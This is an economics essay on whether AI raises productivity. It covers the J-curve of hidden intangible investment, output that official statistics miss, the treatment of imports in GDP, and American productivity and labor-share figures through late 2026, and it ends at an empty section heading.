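Researchers can use Belgian tax records to measure hidden investment without share prices. Belgian firms must report their sales to each business customer, apart from very small sales. *Unveiling the J-curve* (Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, 2025) uses these reports from 2002 to 2019 to calculate how much each firm bought from suppliers of software, research, design, advertising, training and consulting, and adds survey data on firms' own R&D.

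Companies usually record such purchases as running costs, like electricity. Counting them as investment raises the average firm's value added by about 10%, from €877,000 to €964,000 a year.

Bijnens and colleagues then looked for years in which a firm's intangible spending was at least three times its average in other years. Almost half of the roughly 200,000 firms had such a spike. They compared firms after their first spike with firms whose first spike came at least seven years later. They report that the spike caused standard calculations to understate TFP by about 3% over seven years. For comparison, measured TFP typically grew by 1% a year. The errors were largest for small, young firms with little physical capital.

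The study measures the gap between standard TFP and TFP corrected for intangibles. That gap shows how large the accounting error can be, but not whether any particular investment paid off. If a firm spends €100,000 on a training course that teaches its staff nothing, the correction still counts the course as a €100,000 asset.

Bijnens and colleagues separately estimate that an extra euro of intangible capital is associated, on average, with about €0.98 more output a year, compared with €0.16 for physical capital. A return that high is hard to take literally. The association may arise because successful firms have more money to spend on consultants and software.

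*Short and Medium-term Effects of Intangible Capital on Firm Growth*, a study of Austrian firms by Friesenbichler and Kügler (2025), found nearly the reverse of a J-curve. Firms that invested in intangibles had faster productivity growth in the short term, but the medium-term effects were limited and mostly confined to the best-performing firms.

### Early losses at American factories

The most direct evidence on AI comes from American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to survey factories about AI in 2021, before ChatGPT. About 23% of factories used some form of AI, such as cameras that detect defects or software that predicts when a machine will fail.

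Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. Among about 28,500 factories, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity (TFP), after accounting for size, industry, equipment, management practices and other digital tools. In a second dataset, which followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, the same increase was associated with a fall in TFP of about 1.9% relative to other firms.

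McElheran and colleagues also tried to isolate the causal effect with an instrumental variable, whether the factory's manager had reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. The estimated loss was far larger, about 44%, but it applies only to factories whose decision to use AI depended on having that expertise, about 3% of the sample.

The 44% figure deserves caution because it rests on a small difference in AI use. Factories that reported no lack of expertise used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI than the others, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. The method attributes the whole productivity gap to the difference in AI use, which multiplies the gap by about twelve. If the two groups also differed in some other way that affected productivity, the resulting error would be multiplied by the same amount. The smaller estimates are probably a better guide to the typical factory.

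Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster over those four years. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in sales and 0.3% more in sales per worker. The gains were largest among young firms.

These later gains are small compared with the early losses. A 0.3% gain in sales per worker would make up for less than a fifth of the earlier 1.9% fall in TFP, although the two measures aren't quite the same. We also can't tell from these estimates how much of the gains came from expansion and how much from replacing workers. Subtracting the estimated employment growth from the estimated sales growth gives a fall in sales per worker instead of the estimated rise, because each of the three estimates adjusts for a different starting value. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weaker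 for the later gains than for the early losses, and that the true long-term effects could be less favorable.

### Hidden output and lost output

In the example at the start of this section, the firm never becomes less efficient. Its output seems to fall only because nobody counts the new procedures. McElheran and colleagues think much of the loss at American factories was real, because it came with visible disruption. Factories that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs.

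The two explanations overlap. If a factory loses a week of production while its staff learn to use a new system, it has given up those goods to build a skill, which is an intangible asset. This creates the same accounting error as in the example.

But a factory can also lose know-how. At factories at least 25 years old, AI use led managers to drop practices that had worked well, such as making sure workers knew the production targets and reviewing performance figures with them. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these practices accounts for about half of the TFP loss at these factories. A correction for hidden investment should not add the lost output back, because the factories were losing know-how rather than building it.

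Some of the benefits may also appear at a company's other factories. Factories that didn't use AI were more productive if other factories in the same company did. A loss at one factory could therefore be part of an investment that pays off for the company as a whole.

### How to tell a J-curve from a failed investment

Productivity would also fall if an investment had simply failed. Suppose a second firm gives up 4 units a year for three years, like the firm in the example, but its new procedures never work. Its measured output runs 100, 96, 96, 96, 100. This is the same as the successful firm's output in year 1, and only 2 units different by year 3.

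When the failed firm gives up on the project in year 4, its measured productivity also rebounds, rising by 4.2%, not far below the successful firm's 5.1%. A rebound is therefore weak evidence of a J-curve. The firms differ in that the successful one ends up above its starting point, while the failed one only returns to it.

No evidence could count against the theory if its supporters can explain every fall in productivity as investment and every missing gain as delay. Several observations would make it easier to test.

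| Observation | If the investment is paying off | If it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training, data and redesign | Large enough to explain the fall in productivity | Either too small to explain the fall, or large with no later benefit |
| Productivity once the spending levels off | Higher than at similar firms that did not invest | The same as at similar firms, or lower |
| Which adopters gain | Those that invested most in intangibles | No link with intangible investment |
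| Results that include firms that closed or abandoned AI | Still positive on average | Gains disappear |
| Market value | Stays above recorded assets, and higher profits follow | May rise at first, but falls when profits don't arrive |

The first row casts doubt on the largest estimate from American factories, a 44% fall in measured productivity. A firm that puts 4% of its output into hidden assets should see measured productivity fall by about 4%, so for hidden investment alone to explain the 44% fall, a factory would have to put nearly half its output into training and redesign.

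Evidence on the second row is limited. The surviving early adopters in American manufacturing grew faster, but studies of survivors leave out the worst failures. If ten firms invest, five gain 3% and five close, the survivors' average gain is still 3%. The lower revenue at early adopters in the earnings-call study could have resulted from either investment or a mistake.

The third row has better support. Among American listed companies, productivity gains came from the AI jobs that build organization capital, as expected from the J-curve. Fully electrified cotton mills also seem to have gained more than mills that added motors to their old equipment. In both cases, though, better-managed firms might have been more likely to reorganize and would have done well even without reorganizing.

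Market value is useful mainly when combined with later profits. Investors can be wrong about a technology for years, so a high share price shows only what they expect. The evidence would be much stronger if the companies with the largest estimated hidden assets in 2026 earned more from their ordinary assets than similar companies by 2030.

In the example, an investment with a 25% annual return should raise measured output above its starting level in year 4 and make up for the lost output by the end of year 6. A company that expects a J-curve from AI could set a similar deadline by recording what it is spending, the return it expects and the year in which it expects a net gain. If that year passes without a gain, and the company has not invested more in the meantime, the investment was probably worth less than it thought.

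### What a J-curve hides when AI replaces labor

The J-curve concerns the timing of productivity gains, and it looks nearly the same whether a firm expands or replaces workers. Suppose the firm in the example has 100 workers who each make one unit a year, but its customers want exactly 100 units a year. It hires four people in year 1 to build the new procedures. As the procedures start to work, it needs fewer people in production, and after year 3 it no longer needs the builders.

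| Year | Expanding firm: output | Expanding firm: workers | Replacing firm: output | Replacing firm: workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 104 |
| 2 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 103 |
| 3 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| 4 | 103 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

Output per worker follows almost the same path at both firms. A payroll study that ended in year 3 would show that the replacing firm had created jobs, although the firm was building a system that would let it employ fewer people than before. Some of the hiring at companies that spend heavily on AI could be temporary for the same reason, though those companies also hired salespeople and customer service staff, who are less likely to be building AI systems.

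Employment can also fall before it grows. In the American factories, the instrumental-variable estimates show employment falling along with productivity. Early adopters that survived went on to add jobs faster than other firms. Because output also fell at first, the early job cuts weren't strictly replacement, which means making the same output with fewer people.

Hidden investment also distorts the labor share, which in the task model distinguishes AI that takes over tasks from AI that makes workers faster. Suppose the expanding firm pays its workers the equivalent of 60 units every year. In year 1 their measured share of output rises from 60% to 62.5%, because their pay includes the work of building new procedures but measured output leaves those procedures out. By year 4 the share has dropped to 58.3%, a fall of 4.2 percentage points since year 1. If output included the new procedures,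 the fall would be only 1.7 points. Someone who looked only at the measured figures could mistake the end of an investment phase for automation.

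## How much of AI's output do official statistics miss?

Official statistics miss some of what AI produces, but nobody has a reliable total. The best-measured part is the benefit Americans get from chatbots, which was about $172 billion a year by early 2026, or roughly half a percent of GDP. Most of that wouldn't belong in GDP even if the statistics were perfect. Errors in measuring the quality and prices of services are harder to estimate. All of this output reaches users right away, unlike the unmeasured investment behind the J-curve, but statisticians value it wrongly or leave it out.

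### Better quality at the same price

If a product improves while its price stays the same, statisticians should treat the improvement as a price cut, so that real output rises.

Suppose a tutoring company gives 10,000 lessons a year with 100 tutors. AI helps the tutors prepare, and students learn 10% more per lesson. The company then needs 95 tutors to give the same number of lessons, at the same price. If statisticians miss the improvement in the lessons, they will record the same output from 5% less labor, which looks like pure replacement. If they count it, they will record 10% more output, and about two-thirds of the productivity gain will be expansion.

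Statisticians can adjust prices for quality, but their methods work best for goods with stable, visible features, such as cars. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that AI services improve quickly and in ways that are hard to observe. In health care, where statisticians often estimate output from costs or revenue, AI could make diagnoses more accurate without changing recorded output.

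Added features can also look like inflation. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that software prices have risen recently, perhaps partly because companies have built AI into their programs. If a program's price rises from $10 to $12 and the new AI assistant is worth the extra $2, real output per copy has risen by 20%. Without a quality adjustment, the figures would show 20% inflation and no extra output.

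Official statistics can also miss a fall in quality. If a company replaces its telephone agents with a chatbot that solves fewer problems, the figures may show the same output from less labor, even though customers are getting worse service.

### Prices that fall faster than the indexes show

A price index usually tracks the same product over time, so it can miss the saving when customers switch to a cheaper product. Suppose a family pays a translator $100 for a document and later pays $10 for an AI translation that is just as good. If neither the translator nor the AI company changes its price, the index doesn't change, so recorded translation output falls by 90% even though the family gets an equally good translation.

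The error matters less for total GDP when the customer is a business. If an exporter buys the translation, the statistics understate both the translation industry's output and the exporter's purchases. The exporter's value added is then too high by the same amount, and the two errors cancel. GDP is wrong only if the price error affects something sold to final users, such as households, or counted as investment.

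The prices of AI services are hard to track. AI companies typically charge by the token, a small piece of text. Suppose an old model costs $1 per million tokens and needs 2 million for a task, while a new one costs $3 per million and needs half a million. The price per token has tripled, but the cost of the task has fallen from $2 to $1.50. Raw token prices are therefore misleading, as Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) explain in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*.

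*Measuring the AI economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the AI sector's quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,500%, or at least 26-fold, in 2024 and again in 2025. If spending had doubled in either year, the quality-adjusted price would have fallen by about 92%. But a 26-fold increase in output doesn't mean that users got 26 times as much benefit, since a household that gets a better answer to a tax question still files only one tax return.

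Price indexes seem to capture some price declines in industries that use AI. New Space Economy's *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (2026) summarizes research from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles American GDP. After 2021, recorded prices rose about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly in the industries that used AI most than in others, after controlling for lasting differences between industries. The result doesn't show that AI was the cause.

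### Free tools and what they are worth to users

GDP doesn't count a household's use of a free chatbot, because the household pays nothing. In May 2025, about 15.5 million people paid for ChatGPT's standard subscription, according to figures that Coyle and Poquiz cite, while an estimated 400 million used ChatGPT every week. But if a free chatbot helps an accountant prepare more tax returns, the extra returns count as the firm's output.

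Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the value of chatbots by asking American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person received one randomly chosen offer of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

share who accept = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β × ln p))

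Here p is the offer, and the survey answers determine α and β. The median value, e^(−α/β), is the offer that half of users would accept. The average value is the area under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer, from $0 to $500. Multiplying the average by the number of users and by 12 months gives the annual total.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
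| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The average is far above the median because a minority of users value chatbots very highly. About 12% refused to give up access even for $500. Counting each of them at $500 accounts for $60 of the average, almost half. The total therefore depends heavily on this small group and on the $500 limit, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a higher limit would raise it. But the choice was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they would really lose access.

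Some of this value may already be in GDP. Almost half of the users surveyed in 2026 used AI for work, so part of its value to them could be sales or pay that the statistics already record.

### Why consumer benefit is not GDP

GDP values a product at its market price. Consumer surplus is the most a person would pay for it minus that price. If someone would pay $50 a month for a chatbot that costs $20, GDP includes the $20 but not the $30 of consumer surplus. If the chatbot becomes free, GDP includes nothing for it, and the surplus rises to $50.

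Almost every product creates consumer surplus. Many people would pay far more for antibiotics or running water than they do. Adding the surplus from chatbots to GDP while leaving out the surplus from everything else would make AI look more important than it is.

Some economists propose a separate measure, GDP-B, that adds the benefits of free and new goods. According to slides by Collis, counting Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth between 2004 and 2017, and counting improvements in smartphones 0.63 points. GDP-B may be a better guide to how much people benefit from technology, but it doesn't measure how productively businesses use labor.

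Free tools can lower GDP. If someone cancels a $15 language course because a free chatbot teaches just as well, consumer spending falls by $15. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of chatbots that accurately sort patients by medical need. If the chatbots make some appointments unnecessary, recorded output could fall while patients do just as well. The economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this output-saving technical change.

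### When statisticians estimate output from inputs

Many public services have no market price, so statisticians estimate their output mainly from what they cost to provide. Suppose a benefits office has 100 employees who process 10,000 claims a year, and AI lets each of them process 25% more. The office can now process the same 10,000 claims with 80 employees, or 12,500 claims with all 100. The table excludes what the office pays for AI and holds pay per employee constant.

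| | Same claims, 80 employees | More claims, 100 employees |
|---|---|---|
| True change in output | 0% | +25% |
| Recorded change in output | −20% | 0% |
| True change in output per employee | +25% | +25% |
| Recorded change in output per employee | 0% | 0% |

Replacement therefore looks like a cut in public services, and expansion doesn't appear at all.

This error affects GDP more than the main American productivity figures, which leave out government and nonprofit organizations. Excluding them avoids a false figure but also omits any gains these organizations make with AI.

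Coyle and Poquiz recommend measuring outcomes. Counting processed claims would solve the problem in the example above, but it wouldn't show whether the office made fewer mistakes. For schools and police forces, statisticians would also have to separate the effect of the service from everything else that affects learning or crime.

### Did missing output explain the slowdown after 2004?

Economists had a similar debate when American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Smartphones, social networks and free online services were spreading at the time, so some economists suspected that the statistics were missing their benefits. Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, tested this idea in four ways and found little support for it.

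In the working-paper version of his study, Syverson (2016) calculated that US GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion, or 15%, higher without the productivity slowdown. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, official statistics would have to be missing that much new output.

The first test compared countries. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30, and the slowdown was no larger where more households had broadband or where digital industries made up more of the economy. The second test compared the missing $2.7 trillion with estimates of the benefit people got from internet access. Most estimates came to less than 5% of the missing amount. The largest, which put a generous value on time spent online, came to $842 billion, less than a third.

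The third test covered the industries that make digital products and services. Their real value added grew by 64% between 2004 and 2015, but it would have grown almost fivefold if they had produced all the missing output.

The fourth test compared GDP with gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up what people and companies earn from production. The two should be equal, but statisticians calculate them from different data. Syverson reasoned that income might exceed recorded output if companies were paying workers to make products that the companies then gave away. GDI did exceed GDP after 2004, but the gap began in 1998, during the productivity boom, and it reflected high profits rather than high pay.

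The same comparison shows no large gap today. Real GDI grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2026 and real GDP at 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But this is the weakest of the four tests, especially for AI. If a company loses money running a free chatbot, the loss offsets its staff's pay in GDI, so no gap appears.

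### Why errors have to grow

As with hidden investment, missing output makes growth look too low only if the missing share rises. Suppose true output rises by 3%, from 100 to 103. If the statistics miss 5% of output in both years, recorded output also grows by 3%. But if the missing share rises from 5% to 6%, recorded output grows by only 1.9%, from 95 to 96.8.

AI could meet this condition more easily than older technologies. Few people used chatbots before late 2022, so nearly everything the statistics miss about them is new. But the missing amounts are small so far. Even if all $172 billion of consumer benefit counted as output, it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to US economic growth since ChatGPT appeared.

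Mismeasuring the prices consumers pay for AI probably has a limited effect too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from the main AI companies at $14.2 billion in 2025. If Americans had paid all of it, that would have been about 0.05% of U.S. GDP. Missing a 50% fall in quality-adjusted prices would then hide about 0.03 percentage points of growth, and missing a 90% fall would hide about 0.1 to 0.2 points.

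Unrecorded quality gains in ordinary services could matter more. If AI improved services worth a fifth of GDP by 1% a year and the statistics missed it, measured growth would be 0.2 percentage points too low. With a 5% annual improvement, the error would be one point. Syverson's results give reason to doubt that such errors are large, but they can't rule out large errors for AI because nobody has measured these gains across the economy.

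### Data centers and imported chips

Spending on AI equipment appears in GDP long before anyone knows how useful the equipment will be. The usual formula is

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, of which $70 million goes to imported servers and $30 million to American construction work. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $70 million, and GDP rises by $30 million. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes them even though they were made abroad.

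Subtracting imports makes a large difference to AI's measured contribution to growth. Soto and colleagues estimated that AI-related spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts had subtracted 0.45 points.

Estimates for 2025 vary even more. The St. Louis Fed attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment, while the chief economist of Goldman Sachs put its contribution for the whole year at "basically zero" (Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports both). The estimates cover different periods, and much of the remaining difference probably comes from how they treat imports. Economists also have to decide which spending to count, because GDP has no separate line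 for AI.

The boom continued in 2026. Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to the first official estimate (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Imports of chips and other AI-related goods also surged.

None of this shows that businesses using AI produce more. A new data center counts as output when people build it, even if it later stands empty. Technology companies are spending because they expect customers to want AI, and they could be wrong. To find out whether AI raises output elsewhere, economists have to look at the accountants, shops and factories that use it.

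An AI purchase by one of those users may not raise GDP directly. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) explains that the national accounts count custom AI software as investment if a company will use it for years, so it adds to GDP. The accounts subtract the cost of a short subscription, like the rented AI in earlier examples, from the customer's value added, so the subscription raises GDP only if the customer produces more or saves on other purchases.

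Statisticians are working on better figures. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts classifies AI as a distinct type of software. In June 2026 BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year, and Britain's Office for National Statistics is preparing a separate account for AI. These figures should show more clearly how much AI companies produce, but measuring what their customers gain will require better data on quality, prices and the use of AI at work.

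### How each error changes the picture

Most of these errors understate output, so a business that is expanding with AI can look as if it is only replacing workers, and one that is replacing workers can look as if it is shrinking. The investment boom has the opposite effect, because growth from building data centers can hide the replacement of workers at the firms that use them.

| Error | Effect on the figures | What it can make AI look like |
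|---|---|---|
| Statisticians miss an improvement in quality | Output too low | Expansion looks like replacement if hours fall, or like no gain if they don't |
| Statisticians miss a decline in quality | Output too high | A fall in output looks like replacement |
| The price index misses the saving when customers switch to AI | Output too low | Expansion looks like replacement, and replacement looks like weak demand |
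| A free AI tool takes the place of a paid service | Recorded output falls, although people still get the service | Replacement looks like weak demand |
| Statisticians estimate output from labor costs | Output follows labor, whatever AI does | Expansion looks like no change, and replacement looks like a cut in services |
| Readers treat AI investment as evidence of gains among AI users | GDP may be correct, but the growth comes from building data centers | Replacement at AI users looks like expansion |
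| Analysts count AI investment without subtracting imports | AI's contribution to GDP too high | Expansion looks larger than it is |

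## What do national productivity figures show in 2026?

American businesses are producing much more than in 2019 with only slightly more labor, and productivity has grown faster since mid-2022 than it did in the 2010s. These figures don't show how much of the gain comes from AI. The pickup began before businesses spent much on AI, and productivity growth has not clearly increased more in industries that use AI heavily than in others. AI may have contributed since then.

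### Output and hours since 2019

The table applies the identity introduced at the start to American businesses outside farming, using data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. All figures are percentages. An annual rate is how much something would grow in a year if it kept growing at the quarter's pace.

| Period | Output | Hours | Labor productivity |
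|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026, per year | +2.7 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | +2.6 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate, first estimate | +3.7 | +0.1 | +3.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate, revised | +4.9 | 0.0 | +4.9 |

Since late 2019, output has risen by about 20% and hours by about 3%. Productivity grew by only 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019. But the current pace is close to the average of 2.2% since 1947 and well below that of the computer boom.

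The gains are also uneven. Manufacturing productivity has grown by just 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the past year. In the 1920s, when factories were switching to electric motors, productivity growth sped up in nearly every branch of manufacturing.

### How far a single quarter can mislead

Statisticians raised their estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9% within about a month, almost entirely because they revised output upward. These are annual rates, which multiply any revision to quarterly growth by about four. Estimated growth over the three months rose from about 0.9% to about 1.2%, so the revision added only about 0.3% to the level of productivity.

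The same error matters much less over longer periods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first reported growth over the past year as 2.1%, and the figure is now 2.4%. Spread over the nearly seven years since late 2019, that revision adds about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

The estimate of second-quarter growth also rose, from an initial 1.4% (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026) to 2.1%. Growth had been 1.6% in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a speech by St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem (2026). A single quarter can be misleading, since the first alone would have suggested that the pickup was over and the third that a boom had begun.

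By a rough calculation, it takes more than six years of data to tell a productivity growth trend of 2.3% from one of 1.5%. If quarterly growth rates typically differ from the underlying trend by 2 points, as they have lately, the average of n quarters has a standard error of 2/√n. The 0.8-point gap between the two trends should be at least twice that error, which requires 25 quarters.

Economists at the Federal Reserve use a more elaborate version of this reasoning. In their models, the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and they estimate the probability that it is now in a high-growth period. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) put that probability at 57% for the end of 2025 using labor productivity, but only 21% using total factor productivity (TFP). Musalem's staff estimated 25% for the first quarter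 of 2026. None of these estimates includes data from the strong third quarter.

A low probability doesn't rule out a boom. When the San Francisco economists ran their model on data only up to 1997, the results were unclear about whether productivity growth had entered a high period, although the computer boom was already under way.

### The dispute over a harvest phase

In February 2026, two economists drew opposite conclusions from the American data (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the J-curve and payroll studies described earlier, argued that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", in which earlier efforts lead to measurable output. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic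 data."

Brynjolfsson's argument started from a government revision that cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had still grown at a healthy pace, and he calculated that productivity had risen by about 2.7% that year, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. The revision accounts for only about a quarter of a percentage point of that growth, because the jobs it removed amount to about a quarter of a percent of American employment.

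Official annual figures are less dramatic, with productivity growth of 2.2% in 2025, down from 3.0% in 2024, according to *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*, a summary on the Wichita Liberty blog. Growth in 2025 was still faster than in the 2010s, but the slowdown from 2024 is not what one would expect if productivity gains from AI were starting to appear.

Slok saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, nor in the profit margins and earnings forecasts of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. This is slightly overstated if it means that productivity growth had not picked up at all, but more defensible if it means that the national data don't show that AI was the cause. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) does, however, report early signs of benefit at a small number of large firms outside technology that lead in adopting AI.

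The two economists disagree less than their headlines suggest. Slok allowed that a J-curve might be delaying the gains, and Brynjolfsson said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend. Productivity grew 0.8%, 2.1% and 4.9% in the next three quarters, an average of 2.6%. These figures are consistent with Brynjolfsson's view, but also with a pickup unrelated to AI.

Fast productivity growth alone can't show that firms have begun to benefit from their earlier investments in AI. Economists would also need to show that spending on new skills and procedures has leveled off at the firms whose productivity is rising.

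### Did the timing and the industries fit AI?

Syverson's August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group looks for AI's effect on the national figures in two ways, starting with the timing of productivity growth. After large swings during the pandemic, which Syverson thinks were mostly an artifact of measurement, productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. The pickup began before ChatGPT appeared, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, so AI is unlikely to have started it. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI.

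The timing is weak evidence of what has sustained the growth since. If another cause added 0.7 points in 2022 and then faded while AI's contribution grew from zero to 0.7, total growth would have stayed the same. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts.

The second test compares industries. Syverson multiplied each sector's productivity growth by its share of all hours worked to get its contribution to national growth. He then compared how much that contribution changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the sector's AI use in the Census Bureau's survey. The contribution tended to rise more in sectors that used more AI, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance.

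Much of the correlation's weakness comes from retail, where productivity accelerated sharply despite little use of AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson rightly warns against relying on that result. With so few sectors, dropping the one that fits worst will nearly always make a pattern look stronger, and retail's acceleration is evidence that something other than AI can raise productivity.

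A similar test at the San Francisco Fed found no link. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compared 2024–2025 with 2006–2019. Professional services increased its contribution more than other industries did, but the other three sectors that use AI most (information, finance and education) did not.

Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers, rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's output per worker has grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010.

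The information sector employs 1.8% of workers, so weighting its extra 6 points of growth by employment gives a contribution of about 0.1 points. But in the same data, an information worker produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for roughly 7% of output. Weighting by output gives a contribution of about 0.4 points, a large part of the national pickup. The choice of weights could therefore determine whether a test like Syverson's finds an effect.

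The 0.4 points may have little to do with AI making workers more productive, though. The information sector sells computing power and software to the rest of the economy, so part of its growth could come from customers' demand for AI. The figure also covers only one year, in a sector where prices are hard to measure.

### More capital per worker

Much of the pickup in productivity growth comes from investment. Li calculates that output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% in 2005–2022. Capital investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points, nearly double their earlier contribution. Total factor productivity (TFP), which Li adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, grew by 0.7% a year, up from 0.5%, so it explains only about a fifth of the acceleration. During the computer boom, it grew by about 2%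 a year.

The adjustment matters because a factory that adds a night shift gets more from the same machines without any new technology. Such gains end when the machines are running all the time. Musalem similarly expects a recovery based on automation and capital deepening to be less persistent, because firms have to keep investing to keep productivity growing.

Capital deepening and AI partly overlap as explanations, because data centers and AI chips are themselves capital. Growth accounting also counts the expected contribution of new equipment to output, whether or not anyone uses it. An idle data center therefore raises capital's measured contribution to growth and lowers measured TFP. Equipment that is not yet in full use could explain some of the recent combination of high capital deepening and modest TFP growth. The San Francisco Fed notes that labor productivity also grew faster than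 TFP in the mid-1990s, shortly before the larger gains appeared.

### New jobs, new firms and weak hiring

Syverson points to another possible cause of the initial pickup. Productivity growth accelerated just as many Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses as the pandemic eased. Workers produce more in jobs that suit them better, and new firms often bring better methods.

This explanation works better for 2022 than for 2026. A move to a better job raises productivity only once, so workers must keep moving for productivity to keep growing this way, and Americans now change jobs much less. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Wells Fargo economist Nicole Cervi says the lack of movement may be holding productivity back. New firms could still be contributing, because they can take years to grow.

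Hiring is weak too. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, and suggests that the surge in productivity could explain this. But weak hiring could also be raising productivity. When employers hire few beginners, the average worker becomes more experienced, and output per hour rises without any new technology. Slow job growth also isn't separate evidence of high productivity, because hours are part of the productivity calculation.

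### A record low labor share

Workers received 52.7% of the value of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The second-quarter share, as first reported, was already a record low of 52.9% (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the economy, fell to 49.6% (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

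The labor share falls when pay grows more slowly than productivity:

growth of labor share ≈ growth of real hourly pay − growth of labor productivity

Real hourly pay, including benefits, rose by 0.7% over the past year, while productivity rose by 2.4%. This implies that labor's share of output fell by 1.7%, or about 0.9 percentage points. The estimate is approximate because the official pay figure is adjusted for inflation using consumer prices, while the calculation requires the prices of what businesses produce.

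The labor share's record low is more meaningful than its latest fall, because a single quarter's change in the share is as unreliable as a quarter's productivity growth. If the revision raised the money value of output by 0.3%, it lowered the measured share by about 0.16 points, which is most of the apparent fall since the second quarter.

The task model predicts that the labor share falls when AI takes over tasks, but other causes can also lower it. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% over the year. Higher prices could explain this as easily as automation. The national labor share also falls if industries that pay out little of their income in wages, such as data centers, grow faster than the rest, even if AI takes over no tasks.

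### Would other countries show the same pickup?

Businesses in most advanced economies can buy the same AI models, so comparing productivity across countries could help separate AI's effect from that of factors specific to the United States.

Executives' forecasts in a survey by Yotzov and colleagues imply that AI will raise annual productivity growth by roughly 0.8 percentage points in the United States and 0.6 in Britain. If those forecasts are right, growth should pick up by almost as much in Britain as in the United States. A much larger pickup in the United States would suggest that something other than AI contributed, such as the country's surge in new businesses, or that American firms were making better use of AI.

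The same survey casts doubt on AI as the main cause of the pickup so far. The executives' average estimate of AI's effect over the previous three years is only 0.1 points a year, while American productivity growth has risen by about 0.7 points a year. The company survey by Baslandze and colleagues implies a larger gain from AI, 0.6% in 2025 alone, but the pickup had started three years earlier.

### What flat hours can and can't show

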